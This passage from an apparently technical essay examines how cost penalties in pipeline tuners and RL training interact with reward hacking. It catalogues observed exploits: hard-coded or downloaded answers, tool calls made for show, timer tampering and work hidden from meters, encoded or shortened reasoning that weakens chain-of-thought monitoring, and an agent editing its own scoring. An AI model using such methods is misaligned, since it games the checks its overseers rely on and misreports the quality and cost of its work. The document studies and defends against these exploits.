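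The tuner selects the exploit even at penalty weights too low for the savings to justify the lost quality. Suppose the metric is accurate for the careful pipeline. Choosing the exploit instead saves 8 cents but gives up 0.50 of true quality, which is worthwhile only if a cent is worth more than 0.0625 of quality. The tuner selects the exploit over the careful pipeline at any weight above 0.0025, which is one twenty-fifth of that value.

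For any exploit x and honest pipeline h, the exploit's lead after the charge is

(Mₓ − Mₕ) + λ(Cₕ − Cₓ)

The penalty doesn't depend on whether the work is honest. Raising its weight, λ, therefore increases the exploit's lead over honest work when the exploit incurs a smaller penalty, and reduces that lead when the exploit incurs a larger one.

A cap works a little better. With a limit of 12 cents, the tuner rejects the sprawling pipeline and picks the careful one, because the exploit gets no credit for costing less than the limit. But a limit of 5 cents leaves only the exploit, and if the exploit scores 0.82, it also wins under the 12-cent limit. A Pareto search has the same weakness. All three pipelines are on the front when the exploit scores 0.78, but at 0.82 the careful one drops off, so an owner choosing from the front would never see it.

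### Four kinds of exploit

Which charge works against an exploit depends on whether it costs more or less than honest work, and on whether it leaves the authorised scope:

| | Costs more than honest work | Costs less than honest work |
|---|---|---|
| **Within scope** | Padding an answer or calling tools for show. A resource charge works against it. | Hard-coding the test answers or writing text that pleases the grader. Neither charge works against it, and a resource charge helps it. |
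| **Outside scope** | Searching other systems at length for an answer key. Both charges work against it. | Downloading a known solution. Only a scope charge works against it, and a resource charge helps it. |

This assumes that both meters work. An exploit that tampers with the cost count can be expensive and still look cheap.

The same exploit can also belong in different columns for different tasks. Looking up a leaked answer might cost more than adding two numbers but far less than repairing a large program. The charge gives the exploit an advantage of λ(Cₕ − Cₓ), so it helps the exploit most where honest work is expensive, usually on the hardest tasks.

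### Exploits that cost more than honest work

The clearest evidence that resource penalties can help comes from exploits that involve doing extra work. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models that answer questions about images by writing code to rotate, flip or crop them. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus of up to 1 for using the tools an image required. A model could learn to try rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, which earned the bonus regardless of which rotation was right.

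The team responded with a penalty of 0.5 for any attempt that used at least two more tool-call turns than the image required. A model that recognises a sideways image and rotates it once still gets the full bonus of 1, while one that tries all three rotations now nets 0.5 after the penalty. In one example from a model trained without such penalties, the first rotation turned the image the right way up, but the model kept rotating it, spoiled the image and got the answer wrong.

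Removing the penalties lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 83.7 to 71.2 on V* Bench, and from 60.1 to 55.9 on a test that requires several tools. But the experiment removed three penalties at once, and only the one for extra turns limits resource use. The other two apply when a model crops the wrong part of an image or rotates an image that was already upright. Guo and colleagues also don't report how often the models exploited the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how many exploits the penalties prevented.

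A model can also exploit a metric by writing more. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model trained to name emotions learned to produce long lists of them. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words didn't lower the score and raised the chance of a match. To counter this, *AffectGPT-RL* multiplied the reward by a factor based on the number of emotion words in the model's list and in the correct one. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote longer and longer answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the answers were shorter and grew along with the reasoning. Both studies trained single models, and in both the model raised its reward by writing more, so a length penalty acted directly on the exploit.

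Tool calls made only to earn reward are a harder case. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents that answer questions using web search, document collections and other sources. The usual reward for such agents combines a score for correctly formatted steps and tool calls with a score for the final answer, and has no cost term. The researchers found that agents could earn this reward by making tool calls and ignoring the results. They call this tool-call hacking and describe two signs of it: the agent keeps using a narrow set of tools, or its reasoning and answer stay the same when someone changes the tool results.

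A penalty on each call would discourage calls made only for show, but it wouldn't make the agent use evidence. An agent that already ignores its search results could stop searching and exploit the metric by answering from memory instead. This would avoid the penalty, but the answer would be no better supported than before.

Ma and colleagues instead change what the reward measures. Their agent has to label each result as helpful or unhelpful and cite the passages it relied on. During training, they replace some cited passages with irrelevant text and check whether the agent becomes less confident that the result was helpful. If it does, the reward goes up. They also reward answers that the cited passages support.

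Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the score of an agent trained on the usual reward from 38.9 to 31.8 on one set of biomedical questions and from 42.1 to 37.6 on another. The paper's own agent dropped less, from 45.6 to 43.9 and from 48.7 to 48.3. It relied less on useless tools even though its reward did not penalize tool calls.

### Downloading the solution

Coding agents often have access to a cheaper route than writing the code. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a model with 9 billion parameters learned by reinforcement learning to repair bugs that an earlier project had planted in real Python packages. The correct source code for such packages is often public. During training, the agent found several ways to get it:

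- It searched the repository's Git history, the record of earlier versions, for the commit with the correct code.
- It downloaded the original source from GitHub with command-line tools.
- It used Python's package installer to fetch a copy of the package.
- It wrote Python code to download the source itself.

The paper does not report what this behaviour cost or how often it occurred. But one download can replace many steps of reading, editing and testing, so a penalty on tokens or tool calls would probably have made downloading more attractive.

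A scope penalty could discourage the downloads if it tracked network access. Reading the Git history is a less clear case, because the history was part of the repository the agent had been asked to repair, and programmers routinely consult such histories. The penalty would apply only if someone had listed the history as off limits.

He and colleagues removed the routes to these exploits instead of penalizing their use. They disabled Git commands, hid the history and blocked network connections except to approved services. This avoids having to find the right penalty weight, and a token penalty can't undo it by making a download score better. But developers have to know the routes before they can remove them. The team found several by having AI agents read records of the training attempts.

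If a scope penalty is the only defence, it has to outweigh both the higher score and the money saved from an exploit, as with the copied customer database. Such penalties can work when detection is reliable. In Shen's reporting tasks, for example, a penalty for violations stopped a model from publishing out-of-date test results instead of making real repairs.

Exploits that use a lot of compute and go outside the permitted scope seem to be rarer in the literature. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face may be an example, since agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their surroundings. A token penalty and a scope penalty would both have lowered the score for that probing.

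### Exploits that neither charge works against

An exploit that uses few resources and stays within scope avoids both the resource and scope penalties, and opportunities for such exploits may be very common. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of command-line tasks for training agents, each with an automatic test of the result. A language model they used to review the tasks judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce the correct solution, and that 10.9% revealed the answer in the files the agent started with. An agent can read such an answer without leaving its scope, and reading one file takes very little compute.

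Ivison and colleagues had the same language model repair the faulty tasks, and dropped those it could not repair. An agent trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on a shorter version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 59.8% for an agent trained on the original set. On the full benchmark, the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, which is close enough that the difference could be noise. They think the repairs helped because the model relied less on shortcuts, but they counted only the weak tests and did not measure how often the agents exploited them.

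Like OTC, which gives no credit for economy when an answer is wrong, *HMPO* (2026) rewards short answers only when they are correct. The reward is zero if the answer is wrong or exceeds a budget of b tokens. Otherwise, the reward for an answer of n tokens is based on cos(πn/2b) plus a constant, with a maximum of 1.

This protects against short answers that the metric marks as wrong, but not against exploits, which the metric accepts by definition. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a constant of zero, an honest correct answer of 800 tokens scores 0.31, while a hard-coded one of 100 tokens scores 0.99. An honest correct answer of 1,100 tokens scores zero. OTC doesn't protect against exploits either.

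An exploit can also be confined to the hard cases, which makes it less noticeable. Suppose 80% of the shop's tickets are easy and 20% are hard. The careful pipeline costs 4 cents per easy ticket and resolves 85% of them, and costs 34 cents per hard ticket and resolves 60%. It still averages 10 cents and 0.80. A mixed pipeline handles easy tickets the same way but sends the stock reply to every hard one. If the grader accepts half of those replies, the mixed pipeline scores 0.78 at 3.6 cents per ticket.

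If the shop had already found and removed the pure exploit, the mixed pipeline would beat the careful one at any weight above about 0.0031. A random check of its replies would find mostly good ones, even though no customer with a difficult problem would get help.

There is some evidence that agents exploit tests more when it is unclear how to solve a problem honestly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found that every model tested cheated far more often on ambiguous problems, although only nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. The paper could not rule out that, as models improve, cheating shifts to harder tasks instead of declining.

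Penalties can discourage exploits of the main metric if they target those exploits directly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using a second model's quality judgements as the reward. During training, another language model regularly reviewed the attempts for bad patterns that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote a penalty for each. A judge then applied the penalties to every attempt.

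Without these penalties, the reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell, and the bad habits spread to most responses. Adding the penalties allowed training to run longer and improved the outside scores. Such a penalty lowers the reward by the same amount whether the exploit is 50 tokens long or 5,000. However, it can only be added after someone or something has noticed the exploit, and the next exploit may look different.

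### Why the tuner can afford to find them

Drexler argued that a lean system would lack the spare resources to devise a perverse plan. That may be true of the pipeline, but in a search over configurations, the tuner finds the exploits. The penalised objective usually counts only the resources the pipeline uses to run an exploit, not those the tuner uses to find it.

A search that used many model calls produced the fixed rules in the ALFWorld configuration. A heavy penalty on the configuration's running costs would not have made the search less able to write them.

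Limiting the search might help more. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how far coding agents' scores on visible tests exceeded their scores on the real objective, and the gap widened as the agents had more steps. A shorter search gives a tuner fewer chances to find an exploit, but also fewer chances to find a real improvement. *HarnessFlow* limits its search to a fixed number of attempts to refine a pipeline. It has no term for running costs and returns the candidate with the highest validation score.

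### Checks that the metric does not record

A charge can lower quality without any exploit if it leads the search to remove safeguards. Suppose the shop's policy check costs 1 cent a ticket, one real ticket in 500 is a fraudulent refund claim, and the average claim is for $60. If the check catches every fraudulent claim, it saves 12 cents a ticket, twelve times its cost.

A random sample of 50 tickets has a 90% chance of containing no fraudulent claims. If it contains none, the versions with and without the fraud check get the same score, so any penalty for the check favours the version without it.

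Including a fraudulent claim in the test may make things worse. If the grader marks a ticket as resolved whenever the customer gets the refund, a fraud check that blocks the refund lowers the score as well as costing money.

Confirmations are vulnerable for the same reason. Before changing a delivery address, a pipeline might repeat the new address and ask the customer to confirm it. The question uses tokens, and a latency penalty also counts the time the customer takes to reply. If the simulated customers in the test never mistype an address, the question never helps, so the tuner will drop it. Parcels sent to mistyped addresses will then appear only in real use.

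A model can stop doing work that the metric ignores even without a token penalty. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to decide whether posts broke a platform's rules, with a reward that depended only on the final label. During training, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content before the verdict. The reward had no length penalty, although the training algorithm may have had a length bias, which the team later tried to reduce. A token penalty would have added to the pressure to shorten the explanations.

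Auditors can also check for exploits by reading an agent's written reasoning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote when they took them. For six of the seven agents, 88% to 100% of these runs showed some awareness of the shortcut. In about a third of its own such runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid, then submitted the result anyway. A penalty that shortens the reasoning may remove the passage that would have alerted the auditor while leaving the shortcut in place.

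Trial runs are another kind of unrecorded work. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, taught models to experiment with unfamiliar tools before relying on them. They warn that when training rewards the accuracy of tool calls, a model may learn to make fewer trial calls and then cope badly with new tools. They did not test a penalty on each call, but it would give the model more reason to skip trials, since it would apply equally to trial calls and calls that contribute to the answer.

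Their own reward covered only correct formatting and a correct answer, and their models first learned from examples that included trial calls. On a benchmark outside the training data, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 86% of tasks. The untrained model solved 69%, and versions trained by four other methods solved 56% to 68%. The examples and the reward differed between methods, so the comparison can't show how much the trial calls contributed.

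An owner can protect a check by making its benefit count in the score that the tuner optimizes. Suppose the shop includes five fraudulent claims among its 50 test tickets and counts every wrongful refund as a failure. If the check prevents all five failures, it adds 0.10 to the score, and the tuner will keep it as long as the penalty weight is below 0.10 for each cent of cost. For dangers that can't be tested, the shop can place the check outside the part of the pipeline that the tuner is allowed to edit.

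### A search in which exploits became rarer

Selecting for a score doesn't always increase cheating. In a search run by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*), cheating fell even though the search never measured it. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an agent that improves other programs. The models stay the same, so this is a search over configurations. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

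The team tested three agents from this sequence on tasks that played no part in the selection. Each agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. It could see only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the gain remained. They repeated this for 38 combinations of kernel and training program:

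| Agent | Combinations with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Agent that people had developed over two years | 39% |

The only limit on cost was a dollar cap, the same for every agent on a given task, which covered both the agent's tokens and running its programs. Agents earned nothing for spending less than the cap, so the result doesn't show that a cost penalty reduces exploits.

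The cap still created some pressure to save money, because an agent that spent less on each step could take more steps. The final agent's prompts were shorter than the original's by a factor of about 7 on one benchmark and about 50 on two others. Cheating fell despite this pressure, which counts against the idea that any attempt to save money will make exploits more common.

The most likely protection was that the search selected agents by their scores on private data, not by the results they saw while working. An agent that overfitted or exploited the visible results would tend to do worse on the private data. In the shop's example, a private test that measured the stock reply's true quality would lower its score from 0.78 to 0.30. The stock reply would then beat the careful pipeline only at penalty weights above 0.0625, instead of 0.0025.

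Srikanth and colleagues could not say which rewrites reduced the cheating. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that its score will depend on private data and that it should prefer robust solutions, which may have helped. Another new rule, meant to avoid choosing a lucky result, never changed which solution the agent submitted. The fall from 55% to 32% is also only about nine combinations out of 38, and it comes from one of three runs.

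One of the changes in the final agent's code fixed a real fault in the scoring. On one task, a single failed test case made the private scoring program crash on every test case, and the patch prevented this. But it also shows that a rewrite could affect how the system scored its own work, and a less benign rewrite might have changed the scoring to raise the system's grade.

### Measuring exploits with and without a charge

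Literature searches have found no experiment that compares how often a pipeline tuner selects exploits with and without a cost penalty. The argument that penalties favour cheap exploits is sound arithmetic, but it applies only when such an exploit is among the candidates. It is still unknown how often exploits appear among the candidates and how often they cost less than the legitimate alternative.

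The closest evidence comes from studies of related questions. *SpecBench* varied the number of steps but not the penalty per step. Guo and colleagues compared training with and without penalties, but they used a single model and measured accuracy instead of exploits. Srikanth and colleagues measured exploits in a search over configurations, but gave every agent the same budget.

A direct test would be fairly simple to build. *BAITBENCH* already has tasks with optional shortcuts, which agents left alone in 42.9% of runs. The same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes did not on tasks with the same structure, so a tuner would have both behaviours to choose from. Researchers could run one tuner on such tasks at several penalty weights and count how many winning configurations rely on the shortcut. They would also need to record the cost of both the shortcut and the honest solution, because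 the predicted effect reverses when the shortcut costs more.

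## How can measured cost fall while real use does not?

A penalty term is a proxy, just as the main metric is. The tuner subtracts what the meter reads, and the meter may read less than the pipeline uses. Let C be the real use of some resource and h the part that the meter misses. The penalised score is then

M − λ(C − h) = M − λC + λh

so hiding a cent of use raises the score exactly as much as saving one. Suppose one rewrite of the shop's support pipeline saves 3 cents a ticket by reading fewer articles, and another moves 8 cents of work to a server that the meter doesn't cover. If both resolve the same tickets, the tuner picks the second at any positive weight, although it saves nothing. Raising the weight only increases its lead.

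### Work that moves to an uncharged place

Whether it matters that a cost measure leaves out an operation depends on what the measure is for. MOAR, the tuner for document pipelines, counts ordinary code as free. This was reasonable because Wei and colleagues wanted to minimise spending, and they note that the method could also cover other measures, such as latency. But counting code as free does nothing to limit how much data the code reads. If the shop's tuner replaced a model call that reads one order with a script that scans every order in the database, the measured cost would fall to zero while the pipeline read far more records.

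Measured cost can also fall when work is counted under the wrong label. Hybrid reasoning models either reason at length or answer directly, depending on the question, and some training methods give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, AutoThink, after its first stage of reinforcement learning. The training method classed a reply as direct if it began by closing the section reserved for reasoning, but the model often closed that section and then reasoned anyway. On the AIME 2024 problems, replies classed as direct averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9% fewer than the 11,976 for openly reasoned replies.

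An earlier remedy put the same token limit on every direct reply. This works poorly because an easy question can take fewer tokens with reasoning than a hard one takes without it. Gan's team set a separate limit for each question. They sampled several replies and, among those that reasoned openly, averaged the length of the solution after the reasoning. A direct reply more than twice that long got a reward of −2, whether or not it was correct. A correct direct reply within the limit got 2, and a correct reasoned reply got 1.

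Models trained this way used about half as many tokens as the original models and were more accurate. On every test set, fewer than 10% of their direct replies contained hidden reasoning. But the limit depends on text the model writes, so longer solutions after open reasoning would raise it, and the reward does not penalize them.

Some cost measures count a sign of the work rather than the work itself. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm", which models tend to write when they reconsider. Near the end of training, the average reply to a mathematics problem had 0.6 of these words with the penalty and 7.3 without it. The reported rates per thousand characters imply that replies were also shorter with the penalty, at roughly 2,900 characters instead of 9,700. But a model could reconsider just as often using different words. *Correct Answers,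 Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by McCarthy and colleagues in which penalising specific strings led to encoded reasoning.

Work that moves outside a cost measure is often easy to count once someone knows where it went. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) describes a model that does some of its reasoning inside the code it writes. On the HumanEval programming problems, it used 215.6 tokens of reasoning before the code, 30% fewer than the 309.4 used by a model trained in the ordinary way. The paper also counts the 22.5 tokens of reasoning inside the code, which reduces the cut to 23%.

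### Packed calls, split accounts and other people's time

The total charged per call falls when a pipeline packs several actions into one call. MOAR has rewriting rules for this. If one model call extracts facts from a document and a second decides whether to keep the document, a rewrite can ask for both in a single prompt and use code, which incurs no charge, to discard the rejected documents. That halves the calls, though the model still makes both judgements. In the shop, a pipeline that can run scripts could put 200 order look-ups into one script, which the meter would count as one tool call even though the database would receive 200 queries.

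A pipeline can avoid a charge that starts only above an allowance by splitting its use across accounts. Suppose each account gets 100 free look-ups and the tuner charges for the excess. A pipeline that makes 300 look-ups through one account is charged for 200, while one that spreads them evenly over three accounts is charged for none. A charge on the total across all accounts, like the shared allowance in Shen's API tasks, would prevent this if the meter covers every account.

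A cost measure may also miss work done by another agent, much as an impact measure misses the actions of a subagent. The coordinating model in *ToolOrchestra* has 8 billion parameters and can call GPT-5, a much stronger model. If the reward penalized only the coordinator's own tokens, sending every question to GPT-5 would appear to cost very little. Instead, it penalizes elapsed time and the cost of the tokens of every model called, at outside providers' prices. On τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, the trained coordinator called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step.

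Measured cost can also fall when work shifts to people or to later tasks. Suppose a terse reply costs 4 cents and half of customers write again after it, while a fuller reply costs 6 cents and a tenth write again. If each message counts as a new ticket, the terse reply looks a third cheaper. If the business counts every message until the problem is over, the terse reply costs 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 cents per problem and the fuller one 6/(1 − 0.1) = 6.7 cents. Neither figure includes the time of customers or of a clerk who has to sort out a muddled case.

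### Interference with the meter

Tasks that ask for faster code are a good place to look for interference with measurement, because the score comes from a timer. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a model that altered the timing function in such a task. An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, recounts METR's wider finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work.

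In 2026, benchmark designers reported many more ways to do this. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tests how fast AI agents can make graphics-processor kernels run. The agents' submissions used these methods, among others:

- They replaced the functions that report elapsed time.
- They ran work in a background thread, or on a second processor queue that the timer did not cover.
- They computed the answer in an initial pass, which satisfied the correctness check, and left the timed repeats empty.
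- They stored the answer from the first run and returned it in later ones.
- They returned an object that did the calculation only when the checker compared it with the right answer, so the work happened during the check.

Only the first method changes the timer. With the others, the timer works properly, but little of the work happens during the period it measures.

Stored answers also appeared in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), where coding agents searched for faster kernels, a task closer to searching over configurations than to training a model. Some early runs reported false speedups of more than 1,000 times. Something similar could happen in a pipeline if the tuner tests each candidate three times on the same tickets. A candidate that stores its answers might cost 10 cents a ticket on the first pass and nothing on the next two, for an average of 3.3 cents. In real use, nearly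 every ticket is new, so it would cost about 10 cents a ticket.

Better tests help but don't catch every exploit. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected an existing benchmark's baseline and added hidden tests, but an audit with two language models as judges still found six confirmed exploits.

A cost measurement can also be wrong without any interference. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reran identical programs on identical tests and found that timing noise could move a program from around the top 30% of a speed ranking to around the bottom 30%. In the worst case, a program's position varied by 74 percentage points. A tuner that tries many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest measured cost will tend to pick one that got a lucky timing, just as it tends to pick one that got a lucky score on the main metric.

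### Length charges and readable reasoning

A token penalty also applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. People and monitoring programs read this text for signs of cheating or outside influence, but a sentence can be useful to them without improving the score. Suppose the shop's drafting model writes that it is granting a refund because the customer threatened to post a bad review. If the reply would be the same without that sentence, the model scores higher by leaving it out, however small the penalty.

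This has limits, because a model sometimes has to write its reasoning down to reach the answer, and removing that reasoning would lower the score. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed its chain of thought to make use of a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use. Wordy reasoning also has drawbacks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that it is harder for weaker models to oversee and takes people more effort to follow.

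The most detailed measurements come from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They used reinforcement learning to train three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They did not search over pipelines. They compared three kinds of length pressure:

- A cap cut each reply off at a fixed length before scoring it.
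- A target told the model how many tokens to use and penalised it for missing in either direction.
- A relative charge rewarded correct replies for being shorter than the model's other replies to the same problem.

They tested the target at three lengths, which made 15 settings in all.

Their measure of faithfulness was how much the reasoning on one question helped other models predict the answer to a similar question. If the predictors are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, they have gained 12 of a possible 40 points, and the score is 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the amount of shortening did not determine the result:

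| Model | Length pressure | Reduction in length | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Target | About 70% | 38.4% → about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Relative charge | 75% | 32.7% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Relative charge | 65% | 29.8% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cap | 42% | No fall |
| Olmo3-7B | Cap | 29% | No fall |

Most of the loss came from the models answering less consistently, which makes their answers harder to predict whatever the reasoning contains. On a set of diabetes cases, for example, the original Olmo model almost always based its answer on the patient's glucose level. After training with the target, its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably. Faithfulness on those cases fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

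Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, which is whether a model that reads only the reasoning can detect that a planted influence changed the answer. Monitorability declined less. When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on a scale from 0 to 1, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter.

The second test used medical questions with an added sentence that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues agreed with it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained with the shortest target lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Of Qwen3-8B's replies that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the suggestion, up from 6%. Some shortened reasoning gave clinical grounds for the answer without mentioning the added sentence that had prompted it.

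Earlier results are also mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability from a penalty on word count, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. MacDermott's models also got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have treated a long passage as only a few words. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a reward for reasoning in the user's language that nearly eliminated language mixing. Such a reward would discourage this workaround, but counting tokens would be a more direct fix.

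In *ExpThink* (2026), training for shorter reasoning cut the use of words such as "but", "wait" and "not sure" by 78.8%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Many of those words probably marked needless second thoughts, but some could have marked doubts about a shortcut, and auditors look for such doubts.

Shorter reasoning can change a model's behaviour too. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 harmful requests. The original model responded safely to 68.8% of them, and a version trained to meet a length target responded safely to 58.8%. Adding "Be concise." to the original model's prompt, an edit that a tuner could make, lowered its rate to 63.0%. But on a separate test of harmful tasks with several steps, the same edit made the model slightly safer.

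These studies trained or prompted single models, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test complex agent tasks. For a pipeline, the results favour penalising length moderately and separately checking what a monitor can still detect. The shop could also exempt a short explanation of each decision from the token penalty, but the pipeline could then move other work into the explanation, as AutoThink did with its direct replies.

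### Designing a meter that is harder to evade

Many of these gaps narrow if the tuner penalizes resource use measured at the boundary of the whole system. The shop would take tokens from the model provider's bill, processor time from the host machines and queries from the database's records. The script with 200 look-ups would then count as 200 look-ups, whichever agent or account runs it. *ToolOrchestra* partly does this by penalizing money and time. This approach still misses resources used outside the boundary, including customers' time and work on a supplier's free service. An administrator key also still adds almost nothing to the penalty.

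Counting attempts as well as effects prevents a pipeline from probing without penalty. If a pipeline makes 100 forbidden requests and only one succeeds, a comparison of records before and after will show at most one change. Tu and Tu's broker scores each request before it runs, so it also counts the other 99. But scoring a request requires working out what it would do. Some *SOL-ExecBench* submissions contained compiled machine code stored as text, which reviewers of the source code missed. Counting every failed attempt also penalises honest mistakes and trial calls.

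The meter should also be somewhere neither the pipeline nor the tuner can change it. *CANN Bench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, requires the measurement path to stay under the evaluator's control. *SOL-ExecBench* checks the memory addresses of its timing functions before and after each run. In a pipeline search, the tuner may be free to edit the code between the model and its tools, including any token counter in that code. Moving the counter to the model provider would prevent tampering, but the pipeline could still use stored answers or do work outside the measured period.

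*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) addresses both problems. It runs the timer in a separate process and measures how long a complete system takes to serve a reply with the new kernel installed. The shop's equivalent would be to measure what it costs to resolve a customer's problem, from the first message to the last, on tickets the pipeline has never seen.

An audit can then check some of the readings by other means. *SOL-ExecBench* estimates the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required arithmetic and move the data, and treats any faster reading as a reason to inspect the code. The shop could set a similar minimum for tokens: if a pipeline summarises a 3,000-token complaint and the meter shows 200 tokens, some of the text was processed outside the meter. A pipeline that hides only part of its work could stay above the minimum, so the shop would also need to inspect a random sample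 of runs in full. If 2% of runs hide work, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

A meter's success rate in testing can be misleading once a search begins. Suppose testers plant 100 violations and the meter catches 95, but the five it misses all use the same supplier's server. Over many rounds, the search will tend to settle on violations that use that server, and the meter will catch none of them. An audit by a different method could find the problem, but if the tuner rejects every candidate the audit flags, the search will start to favour violations that both the meter and the audit miss. It would be better to reserve one audit for the final configuration.
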